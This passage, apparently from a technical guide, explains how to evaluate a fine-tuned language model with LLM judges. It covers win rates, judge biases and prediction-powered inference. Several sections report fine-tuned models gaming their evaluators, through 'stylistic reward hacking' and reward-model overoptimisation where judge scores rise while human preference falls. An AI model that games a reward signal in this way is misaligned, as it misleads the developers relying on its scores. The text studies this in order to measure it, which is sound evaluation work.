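1. Draw prompts at random from the target distribution, leaving out any that appeared in training.
2. Generate one answer per prompt from each model, with the system prompt, tools and sampling settings that users will get.
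3. Remove names and self-references, and use neutral labels.
4. Have the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order, using written criteria.
5. Score the prompt 1 if the new model's answer wins in both orders, 0 if the old model's answer does, and ½ in every other case.
6. Average the scores to get the win rate, and report the share of ½s next to it.
7. Compute the win rate separately for prompts where the new model's answer is longer and where it is shorter.
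8. For the interval, draw a new sample of the same size from the prompts, with replacement, and recompute the win rate. Repeat this a thousand times or more and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the new model wins 400 in both orders, the old model wins 320 in both orders, and the other 280 are ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the win rate is (400 + 140)/1,000 = 0.54, with a 95% interval of about 0.51 to 0.57. A team that treated the 2,000 judgments as independent would get an interval about a sixth too narrow, because two judgments of the same pair are correlated. Even the correct interval accounts only for chance, not for any bias in the judge.

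*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several design choices by checking how closely a judge's ranking of 18 models matched the ranking by Chatbot Arena's voters. As with human judges, new prompts helped more than extra comparisons on old ones. Asking the judge which answer was better usually worked better than asking for a verdict on a five-point scale, especially with weaker judges.

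### Prompted judge or reward model

The judge can be a general language model prompted with instructions, or a reward model of the kind used in training. A prompted judge can apply criteria written for the task. It can also use a reference solution, which helps when it might otherwise accept a wrong answer. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted incorrect answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 cases, including some to questions it could solve when asked separately. When the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, it accepted incorrect answers in 3 of 20.

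A reward model takes little enough compute to score every checkpoint during training. But it can't take new instructions, and because it gives each answer a single score, its scores can't represent a cycle in people's preferences.

A judge's accuracy is better compared with a rule that always picks the longer answer than with a coin toss. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues collected 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena and checked how often judges and reward models picked the same answer as the voter. On hard prompts, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the voter 65% to 68% of the time, depending on the instructions. Reward models ranged from 57% to 67%, and the length rule scored 60%. Newer judges may do better.

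A team that uses scores should turn them into a win or a loss on each prompt before averaging. Gao and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 70B scored AlpacaEval answers one at a time, its average scores had a rank correlation of 0.56 with Arena's ranking. Converting the same scores to wins and losses raised the correlation to 0.88, because averaging no longer hid small differences between answers to the same prompt.

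A prompted judge is usually better than a reward model for the final comparison of two models. A reward model is more useful for tracking a training run, as long as the run isn't optimizing that same reward model.

### How often judges agree with people

GDPval's long tasks are a demanding test for a model judge. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader on GPT-5 and found that it agreed with an expert 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. They left out 12 of the 220 tasks, some because the grader had no internet access or could run only Python. They do not regard the grader as a full substitute for experts.

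Judges agree more closely with people when the question is narrow. In *LexPilot* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 applied written criteria to 300 items from Chinese legal consultations, for example to decide whether a client had given enough information. On average, it matched the two experts' agreed label 92.7% of the time, while the experts matched each other 95.3% of the time. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts relabelled a sample of judges' decisions, including whether a formula matched a published one, without seeing the judges' labels. The judges agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, finds moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but large differences between tasks, rubrics and models.

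Such figures can overstate how well a judge agrees with people. Zheng and colleagues' 85% excludes about a third of the votes, those where the human or GPT-4 declared a tie or where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. Such cases are common when the two models being compared are similar. With those votes included, agreement was 66%, compared with 63% between humans on the original questions.

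Measured agreement also depends on how the human ratings are combined. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with people more closely than people agreed with each other, and attributes this to averaging. It compared the judge with the average of three people's ratings, which smooths out individual noise, but compared people with each other one at a time.

A model judge can also have a high overall agreement rate and still fail on the cases that matter. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used models to check a benchmark in which one sentence of each pair is supposed to be better English. The models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person caught 47%. Faulty pairs made up 5.5% of the benchmark,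 so a checker could miss nearly all of them and still agree with people on most pairs.

An agreement rate does not show which model the judge's errors favor, which is its most important limitation for an evaluator. Suppose experts prefer the new model's answer on 56 of 100 prompts and a judge agrees with them on 80. If the judge's 20 errors split evenly, the new model's win rate is still 56%. It rises to 76% if all 20 errors favor the new model and falls to 36% if they all favor the old one. Using more prompts does not average out a single judge's bias, just as it would not average out a single expert's personal taste.

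In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialized medical tool whose maker ran the survey. The three general models then judged the same pairs. They generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but not on the order of the rest. Averaged over five criteria, Kendall's tau between a judge's ranking and the physicians' was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Pooling the three judges gave −0.07. The gaps between systems were also larger in the models' judgments than in the physicians', so the models' margins can't replace human margins even when the order is right.

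With four systems, swapping one pair changes tau by 0.33, and the physicians rated Gemini and Claude nearly equal on accuracy. The physicians also took a median of about two minutes per comparison, so a judge that disagreed with them may sometimes have been right. The study is evidence that judges and hurried specialists choose differently, but it is weaker evidence that the judges chose worse.

### Order effects and consistency

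To test for order bias, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to generate two similar answers to each question, then had model judges compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. Claude-v1 favored the first answer in 75% of cases, but in only 11% after they renamed the two assistants in the prompt, so part of its bias was towards a name. These judges are dated, but a team can repeat the test on any judge by having it compare pairs of answers from the old model.

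Judging each pair of responses in both orders stops position bias from favoring either model. But every pair on which the verdict flips becomes a tie, so the information that the bias destroyed is still lost. Randomizing the order once per prompt requires half as many judgments and also balances the bias over a large sample, but you can't tell which verdicts would have flipped.

A judge that always gives the same verdict can still be wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each score 300 answers three times. The models gave the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of the answers, respectively. But their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28 and 0.34, although the nine human raters correlated at 0.97 with one another. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, so these correlations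 are weak evidence of how a strong judge would do on modern answers. For any judge, though, repeated scoring reveals random variation but doesn't detect a stable bias.

### Length and style

Suppose a judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time, whichever model wrote it, and the new model's answer is longer on 80% of prompts. The new model's win rate is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%, even if its answers are no better. Splitting the results by which model's answer is longer reveals the length bias, because the new model wins 60% of comparisons when its answer is longer and 40% when it is shorter. Weighting the two groups equally gives a win rate of 50%.

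That adjustment can also remove a real improvement, since an answer may be longer because it covers something the other one missed. People also favor longer answers. Arena's voters picked the longer answer about 60% of the time on hard prompts, and every system in Feng and colleagues' study had more wins than losses on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. If the goal is to measure what such people choose, the adjustment should keep their preference for length and remove only the judge's additional preference. A team with a small set of expert labels can estimate that excess by comparing how often the experts and the judge pick the longer answer on the same pairs.

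A preference for padding is easier to recognize as an error. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and inserted a reworded copy of the list that added no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%.

More generally, style can outweigh content in a judge's verdict. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, altered a fine-tuned model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, but rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Judges' style ratings also correlated almost perfectly with their overall verdicts, though this is weaker evidence because the judge gave both ratings in the same reply and one may have influenced the other.

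Recent model judges still respond to presentation. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, took two answers with the same content and added source labels and similar decoration to one of them. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 86% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47%.

Telling the judge to ignore presentation worked on those pairs, but it also made judges less able to detect real differences. Zhao and colleagues tested this instruction on 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion but the decorated one left out a step of the reasoning. Two human annotators both preferred the plain, complete answer in 91 of them. Under stricter instructions, judges stopped choosing the decorated answer but called many of these pairs ties. They could still tell right answers from wrong ones at least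 93% of the time, so a team that checked only whether judges caught gross errors would not have noticed the loss.

Splitting the job into two calls worked better. The model first rewrote both answers in a common format, keeping the reasoning and any gaps in it, and compared the rewritten versions in a separate call. Judges then chose the better answer 96.5% to 100% of the time. This takes twice as many calls, and the rewriting could drop a detail that matters, which is a greater risk with a long report than with the short answers in this test.

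### Preference for its own answers

Model judges often appear to favor their own answers. In Feng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 rated its own answers far higher than the physicians did, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. Patwardhan and colleagues' GPT-5 grader agreed less with experts on the output of OpenAI's stronger models. Experts also agree less with one another on the output of strong models, but the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with one another on output from other companies' models.

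To measure self-preference, researchers usually take questions that the judge answered wrongly and another model answered correctly, then count how often the judge still votes for its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) points out that a judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognize the solution, so it might have voted for the wrong answer whichever model wrote it.

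To control for the difficulty of the questions, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with one from a different model and compared the votes. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5% of being the better one, and gave other models' wrong answers almost exactly the same. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4% and other models' about 42%, a gap of 23 points that question difficulty did not explain. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the usual method had measured, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was mostly in the larger models. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting reduced it in some cases and increased it in others.

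The control is weaker on open-ended tasks, where the researchers relied on other models to identify the worse answer. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Patwardhan and colleagues used the control, so their results could reflect favoritism, task difficulty or a mixture. A vote for a wrong answer distorts the win rate whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. A team can counter favoritism with a judge from a different developer. If the task is too hard for the judge, the team needs a reference solution or a judge that is stronger, not just different.

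### Why fine-tuned models are a hard case

Most studies of judges compare models that differ widely. Gao and colleagues instead recomputed Kendall's tau using only pairs of models with similar Arena ratings, excluding pairs that human voters had not clearly separated. Almost every judge did sharply worse as the ratings got closer. With GPT-4o judging AlpacaEval answers, tau fell from roughly 0.75 over all pairs to about 0.5 for models about 40 points apart, a gap at which the higher-rated model wins about 56% of the time on Arena's scale. This means the judge put about three quarters of the close pairs in the right order, compared with about seven eighths of all pairs.

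Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in individual votes. GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time when one model was far better and about 70% of the time when the two were close.

A small bias in the judge can reverse a narrow preference. Suppose experts prefer the new model's answer 56% of the time, and a judge matches their choice on 70% of pairs. If its errors are random, the judge's win rate for the new model is 0.7 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.524. The margin over 50% has shrunk from 6 points to 2.4, so a bias of 2.5 points towards the old model would reverse the result, however many prompts the team used.

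Gao and colleagues warn about choosing a judge from a leaderboard, because the judges that most often picked the better answer in a pair were not always the best at ranking models. A team should therefore test a judge on pairs of models that are about as closely matched as its own two and for which it already has human results.

A fine-tuned model's answers usually resemble its predecessor's, so a judge's bias towards a family of models may help both models equally. That no longer holds if training has moved the new model's answers towards the kind the judge scores highly.

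### When the judge supplied the training signal

Developers often use a strong language model to label training pairs, or a reward model to score answers during training. If the same model then judges the fine-tuned model, a high win rate shows that the fine-tuned model learned to produce answers that judge scores highly. Ziegler and colleagues gave the same warning about reusing human labelers. With enough training, the judge's score can keep rising while people's preference for the model falls, which is known as overoptimisation.

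A different judge may still share the preferences of the one that supplied the training signal. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. The average score GPT-4 gave the model's answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but the model's accuracy on MMLU rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. Much of the gain in score was probably real, since the original model had no training in conversation. But ChatGPT is closely related to GPT-4, so the score can't show how much of the gain came from more useful answers and how much from answers that resembled the judge's own. Feuer and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which a judge ranked a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model above GPT-4. They attribute this to verbose and blandly polite answers, and call it "stylistic reward hacking."

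A team should list every model that wrote, filtered, labelled or scored its training data, then look for a judge from outside those models' families. It can also run the judge used in training and compare the results. If the new model wins 65% of comparisons under the training judge and 53% under the outside one, much of the gain is probably specific to the training judge. If the two figures match, the team has ruled out errors that only one judge makes, but not errors that both share.

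### What happens when models train on a reward model

Frick and colleagues tested directly which properties of a reward model lead to a model that people prefer. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They used each of nine reward models to choose preferred and rejected answers, then trained a separate copy of the Llama model on each set of choices using DPO. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena with three untuned models and collected 12,190 votes.

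The best copy scored 1216 and the starting model 1178, a gap that corresponds to a win rate of about 55% for the copy. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the starting model, but by less than the margin of error.

The best predictor of a copy's score was its reward model's accuracy, meaning how often the reward model and a human voter picked the same answer from a pair. How well the reward model ranked 20 existing models had almost no correlation with the copy's score. Two of the nine show this contrast on hard prompts.

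| Reward model | Accuracy on single pairs | Rank correlation with voters, 20 models | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 57% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62% | 0.76 | 1204 |

Frick and colleagues suggest that this is because a ranking averages over many answers, so errors on single pairs can cancel, whereas DPO trains on each pair. They also found that a reward model's results on its weaker categories of prompt, such as coding or maths, predicted the outcome better than its average did. With accuracy as the metric, the correlation peaked at 0.80. They attribute the predictive value of the weaker categories to training exploiting whatever weakness the reward model has.

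A judge's accuracy on questions with known answers predicted the Arena scores less well than its accuracy on human votes did. Maths was the most useful single subject. Accuracy on known answers was a better predictor when the Arena scores were adjusted for style, which suggests that accuracy on human votes predicted the scores partly because both reflected the same taste in presentation.

With nine reward models, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics, so the best of them probably looks better than it is. They tested one small starting model with one training method, and they expect that other metrics may matter more for forms of RLHF with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

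The results are most useful before training, when a team can check a candidate reward model's accuracy on each category of prompt and look at the weakest categories first. For judging the finished model, Frick and colleagues think the ability to rank models may matter more than accuracy on single pairs of answers. Neither figure shows how the judge will err when comparing two particular models, so the team needs expert labels on those models' own answers. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends keeping such labels as the quantity to estimate and using the judge's ratings to make the estimate more precise, rather than discarding the labels once the judge has passed a test of agreement with them.

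## Correcting a model judge with a small human sample

If a team can't fully trust its model judge and has too few expert labels to measure a win rate, it can combine the two. Experts judge a random sample of the pairs, and the model judges those pairs and thousands more. The team uses the sample to estimate the difference between the judge's win rate and the experts', then corrects for it. This removes the judge's bias, but it usually saves fewer expert labels than the team would hope.

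### The estimator

Angelopoulos and colleagues named this method prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. Let Y be 1 if an expert prefers the new model's answer and 0 if the expert prefers the old model's, and let f be the judge's verdict on the same pair, coded the same way. Experts and the judge both label n pairs, and the judge alone labels another N. The estimated win rate is

(mean of f over the N pairs) + (mean of Y − f over the n pairs).

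The judge's mean is precise but may be biased. The mean of Y − f estimates that bias with its sign reversed, so adding it to the judge's mean cancels the bias on average. This works even if the team doesn't know what causes the bias, such as a preference for long answers or for the judge's own style.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance as

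Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

With thousands of judge verdicts, Var(f)/N is negligible, so the precision depends on how much Y − f varies from pair to pair. Each disagreement between expert and judge makes Y − f equal +1 or −1 instead of 0. If there are many disagreements, the corrected estimate is noisier than one from the expert labels alone, even if the judge is unbiased.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

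(mean of Y over the n pairs) + λ × (mean of f over the N pairs − mean of f over the n pairs).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the plain estimator. The bracket measures how unusual the experts' sample is. If the judge picks the new model on 62% of the large set but on only 60% of the pairs the experts saw, those pairs were probably slightly unfavorable to the new model, and the estimate should move up. How far it should move depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts'. The best weight is

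λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f)),

and the variance is then

(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)),

where ρ is the correlation between Y and f. With this weight, the variance is never larger than that of the expert labels alone. The formula is a large-sample result, since in practice the team has to estimate λ from the same labels.

Suppose experts evaluate 200 random pairs and choose the new model in 108 of them. The model judge chooses it in 120 of the same 200, and in 62% of 5,000 others. The experts and the judge agree on 132 of the 200 pairs, or 66%. The judge chose the new model in 40 of the 68 disagreements.

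| Method | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62.0% | ± 1.3 points |
| Experts alone | 54.0% | ± 6.9 points |
| Plain PPI | 56.0% | ± 8.2 points |
| Weighted PPI, λ = 0.30 | 54.6% | ± 6.6 points |

The judge's own interval is narrow because it leaves out the judge's bias. After allowing for that bias, the team can't rule out that the two models are equally good. The 5,000 extra verdicts narrowed the experts' interval by about a third of a point on each side.

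### How many labels the judge saves

With unlimited judge verdicts, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between expert and judge verdicts. The judge therefore reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction of about ρ². Chen, Guo and Li recommend this as a rule of thumb for planning a study. When experts and judge each choose the new model about half the time, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. Agreement of 66% gives a correlation of 0.32, which reduces the expert labels needed by about 10%. The table applies this rule to the 731 comparisons that experts alone would need to detect a 56% win rate.

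| Agreement | Correlation | Expert labels, plain PPI | Expert labels, weighted PPI | Saved by weighted PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.32 | 994 | 656 | 10% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 585 | 468 | 36% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 292 | 263 | 64% |

Plain PPI needs more labels than experts alone unless the agreement rate is above 75%.

These agreement rates are illustrative. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time on GDPval, but that figure includes partial credit for ties and comes from comparisons with a human professional's work. Agreement could well be lower when comparing a fine-tuned model with its predecessor, because their answers are closer in quality.

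A limited supply of prompts also reduces the saving, because the judge needs pairs of answers that the experts haven't seen. With 80% agreement but only 1,000 such pairs, the team needs about 560 expert labels instead of 468.

Disagreement among the experts also limits the saving. In GDPval, two experts agreed 71% of the time. A perfect judge would report, for every pair of answers, the exact share of experts who would choose the new model's answer. With balanced labels and no ties, the squared correlation between that share and a single expert's vote is 2 × 0.71 − 1 = 0.42. Even a perfect judge would therefore save only 42% of the labels, because it cannot predict which expert will be asked.

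Most judges fall well short of that. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) applies the same kind of correction to win rates between two models and suggests fine-tuning the judge on the benchmark's existing human labels to raise the correlation. The team has to keep those labels separate from the ones it uses for the correction. A judge trained on the 200 sampled pairs would agree with the experts more often on those pairs than on new ones, so the team would underestimate its bias. If labels are too scarce to set some aside, the team can train the judge on part of them, correct it with the rest, then swap the parts and average the results.

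### When the judge is no better than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for yes/no judgments on random samples, no unbiased estimator that uses only the human and judge scores has a lower variance than weighted PPI. The judge can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²).

Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no better at its task than the evaluated model. Let b be the evaluated model's true score, meaning the share of its outputs that the human labels mark as successes, and let a be the share of outputs on which judge and human labels agree. If

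0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5.

In that case the correction saves at most half of the human labels, however many verdicts the judge gives.

For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge marks 90 of the 100 answers the way an expert would. The model and the judge each make ten mistakes. At best, the judge flags all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones, which gives a ρ² of 0.44. If it flags five wrong answers and five correct ones, ρ² is 0.20. A judge that calls every answer correct also agrees with the expert 90 times out of 100, but it doesn't reduce the number of expert labels needed.

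The theorem's condition compares the judge's agreement with experts, a, to the model's score, b, which in a pairwise comparison is its win rate. If the new model wins 56% of comparisons and the judge agrees with experts on 66% of them, a is greater than b and the theorem doesn't apply. The general limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) still applies. To save half of the labels, a judge needs a correlation of 0.71, which for evenly split verdicts means agreeing with the expert on 85% of pairs, far more than the 66% in this example. The theorem applies more directly when someone marks each model's answers right or wrong, or when the new model beats a weak anchor most of the time.

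Dorner and colleagues used real scores to calculate the largest possible saving. On MMLU, it exceeded half only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 judging pairs of answers, it came close to half for some models but never reached it. The MT-Bench test used the majority verdict where several experts had voted, and dropped every comparison that either the experts or GPT-4 called a tie, so a team comparing two similar models should expect a smaller saving. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no increased the saving on MMLU, but it stayed below half when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

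A judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than this when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the maximum gain rises from the equivalent of twice as many labels to four times as many. Dorner and colleagues report that in earlier published uses of PPI, the gain was rarely equivalent to more than 50% extra labels, which means needing one third fewer labels for the same precision.

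### Modelling the judge's errors

PPI doesn't describe how the judge goes wrong. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, instead estimate the judge's error rates from the human sample. Their method tests whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, but the same algebra works for win rates. The true-positive rate, TPR, is how often the judge picks the new model when the expert does. The false-positive rate, FPR, is how often it picks the new model when the expert prefers the old one. In the example with 200 pairs, TPR is 80/108, or 74%, and FPR is 40/92, or 43%. The two rates connect the judge's win rate to the experts':

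judge's win rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × experts' win rate.

If experts were evenly split, this judge would still choose the new model about 59% of the time. The team should compare the judge's 62% with 59%, not 50%. Feng, Shen and colleagues also raise this threshold to allow for chance error in the two estimated rates. In this example, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level is about 64%, so the judge's 62% is not evidence that experts prefer the new model.

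Solving the equation for the experts' win rate gives 61%, with a 95% interval of more than 20 points in each direction. With the same data, weighted PPI gave an interval of 6.6 points in each direction. The equation's interval is wider because it divides by TPR − FPR, which is only 0.31 for a judge this weak, and this makes every small error about three times larger. Feng, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has less statistical power than versions of PPI, but they accept this because the error rates help a team choose or repair a judge. Here, the judge picks the new model in 43% of the cases where experts prefer the old one, and picks the old model in 26% of the cases where experts prefer the new one. The team would therefore look for something in the new model's answers that sways the judge but not the experts.

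Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026) avoid the unstable division by fitting the model's score and the judge's two error rates together, using all the human and judge labels. They also restrict each error rate to a 75% interval around its value in the human sample. In the example, TPR would have to lie between about 69% and 78%, and FPR between 38% and 49%. Their estimates had up to 9% lower mean squared error than comparable methods, and up to 30% lower than the best alternative when they also grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

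The restriction achieves this by accepting some bias. A 75% interval misses the true rate about a quarter of the time, and the estimate is then biased in a direction the team can't determine. That may be tolerable for tracking a model's failure rate from week to week, but the weighted PPI estimate is easier to defend when the team has to decide whether a margin of a few points is real.

### Choosing which pairs people label

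When experts vote without a model judge, the noise is about the same for every type of prompt, so concentrating votes on some types gains little. With a model judge, the noise that matters is in the gap between the expert's vote and the judge's, which can vary a lot across prompt types. Suppose the judge agrees with experts on 95% of pairs for half of the prompts and does no better than a coin toss on the other half. If the team sends 70% of the expert labels to the second half, it needs about 13% fewer labels than if it splits them evenly.

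The estimate must then correct for this selection by giving more weight to labels from pairs that were less likely to be chosen. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for this that covers both win rates and rankings and can use a model judge. It also derives the labelling plan that gives the narrowest intervals for a given budget. Every pair must have some chance of being labelled, and this chance may depend on the prompt and the models but not on what the expert would have said. Letting experts skip pairs they find hard to decide violates that condition.

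Selection can also bias the results of a judge that the team has checked and found unbiased. Suppose coding and writing each make up half of the traffic, and the judge overstates the new model's win rate by 10 points on coding and understates it by 10 on writing. A check across all the traffic finds no bias because the two errors cancel. If the team then collects 80% of its judge comparisons on coding, the judge overstates the win rate across those comparisons by 6 points.

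*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang et al., 2026) analyses this problem for teams training a reward model. Its method avoids pairs on which a change in people's preferences would look the same as a change in the judge's bias. The method was tested with 17 judges on Chatbot Arena data, against an otherwise identical selection rule that ignored judge bias. It reduced the loss from choosing answers with the learned reward instead of the true one by 29.1%, though the true reward had to be approximated. The result doesn't show which pairs to label when estimating a win rate, but an evaluator faces the same risk of confusing the judge's bias with people's preferences.

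*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses items to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. The judge and several other models first score every item. The method then draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one in which the judge's correlation with the other models is closest to its value over the whole set. People label only that subset. Across 15 datasets, the error in the estimated correlation was 18.7% lower than with a random subset, equivalent to needing 32.5% fewer labels. The method works only to the extent that a subset typical for models is also typical for people, and its estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased. A team could use it to choose between judges, then draw a separate random sample to correct the chosen judge.

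### What the judge's comparisons cannot reveal

Some teams try to correct a judge without any human labels, by estimating its taste for long answers from its own verdicts and subtracting it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the verdicts don't contain the information this requires. They start from a Bradley–Terry model with two added terms:

log-odds that the judge picks A over B = (θ_A − θ_B) + c(x_A − x_B) + κ.

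Here θ is an answer's quality, x is its length or another visible feature, c is how strongly the judge favors that feature, and κ is the judge's bias toward whichever answer comes first.

Suppose a judge picks a long answer over a short one 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1, with the order balanced. The long answer may be better by 1 and the judge indifferent to length, or the answers may be equally good and the judge's preference for length may explain the whole effect. Adding any multiple of x to every answer's quality and subtracting the multiplier from c leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Xu, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where every value of c fitted equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The order preference κ doesn't have this problem, because a team can show the judge the same two answers in both orders.

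Statistical software still returns a value for c because the analyst has added an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues built a test in which this assumption was true. Each answer contained a known number of true and false statements, and they added empty elaboration to some answers regardless of quality. For five inexpensive judges that strongly favored elaboration, the correction raised by 0.20 to 0.32 the share of the five best answers that the ranking recovered, but it made no difference for frontier judges.

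The same correction made the results worse on two existing datasets, SummEval (summaries) and Nectar (chat answers). Xu, Zeng and colleagues attribute such losses to a correlation between quality and length, which causes the correction to remove real quality along with the effect of length. In their simulations, the correction became harmful once that correlation exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. A fine-tuned model that has learned to be more thorough will also write longer answers, so an evaluator can't assume the correlation is low.

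A team can measure how much length affects the judge's choices, without human labels, by writing the same content at two lengths and having the judge compare the versions. This works as long as the rewriting leaves the quality unchanged, but it doesn't measure the effect of features the team didn't vary. Alternatively, the team can check the length correction against trusted human labels and use it only if it improves agreement with them. With at least ten trusted items, Xu, Zeng and colleagues never applied the correction wrongly in 6,000 decisions, although their data can't rule out an error rate of up to 6%.

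PPI avoids the problem because it doesn't require separating quality from length. The experts' labels show how far the judge's win rate is from theirs for these two models, and PPI corrects the judge's win rate using only that difference.

### Conditions for use

The experts' pairs have to be a random sample of the pairs the judge is scoring, unless the team has recorded the selection probabilities and weights the pairs accordingly. When the sample isn't random, the usual reason is that pairs were lost after it was drawn. If experts return 160 of 200 pairs and skip the 40 that would have taken longest, the team has measured the judge's bias only on the quicker pairs. Replacing the 40 with new pairs doesn't help if the experts skip the slow ones among those too, so someone has to finish the original 40.

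The labels also have to measure the target preference, because the correction moves the judge's win rate towards that of the people who supplied them. In the earlier example of 100 programming tasks, a model judge corrected with the two-minute labels would give a win rate of 60%, not the 40% that an hour per pair gives. The two-minute labels could still replace the judge's verdicts, because Dorner and colleagues' analysis applies to any cheap and biased source of scores, including people. A team could collect thousands of two-minute votes and correct them with a small sample of votes from people who spent an hour on each pair.

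When the model changes, the team needs new labels, because the judge's bias can change too. Dorner and colleagues give an example in which a judge marks two-option questions by comparing each model's answer with its own. Every model it marks gets all the questions right that the judge does, plus some others. The judge marks those extra correct answers as errors, so it ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. A correction measured on last month's model would be too small for a better one.

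A team can still use labels from earlier versions to choose a judge and set λ, since any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. But the human verdicts in the estimate itself have to be about the new model's answers. Detecting a 56% win rate with a judge that agrees with experts on 66% of pairs therefore takes 656 new labels for each version of the model. At 109 minutes per comparison, that is about six weeks of work for the same ten experts.

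## Experiments in which the true preference is known

Most teams cannot spend six weeks of expert time on every new version while they are still choosing a training method. They can test the method more easily on a preference they choose themselves. They take a judge that can answer any number of questions, usually a large model, and treat its choices as the true preference.

1. The judge labels a limited number of pairs, perhaps with some deliberate errors. The training method gets these labels and nothing else from the judge.
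2. The team trains a model on the labels.
3. The judge compares the trained model with the original on as many prompts as the team likes.

The last step has no bias to correct, because the judge is right by definition, and adding prompts takes only computing time. Such an experiment can therefore detect even a 51% win rate, which would take ten experts about two and a half years.

Such an experiment tests the training method, not the model the team plans to release. That model will learn from different labels, provided by people, and may fail for reasons that don't arise in the experiment. A method that works in nine simulated runs out of ten is worth trying on real labels, but the team still has to check the resulting model.

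### A reward model as the truth

Much of what researchers know about overoptimisation comes from an experiment of this kind. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how a model's true quality changes as training optimises it more strongly against a reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, because the effects are small and the curves need many measurements. Instead, they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had built for its early assistant InstructGPT, as the true preference.

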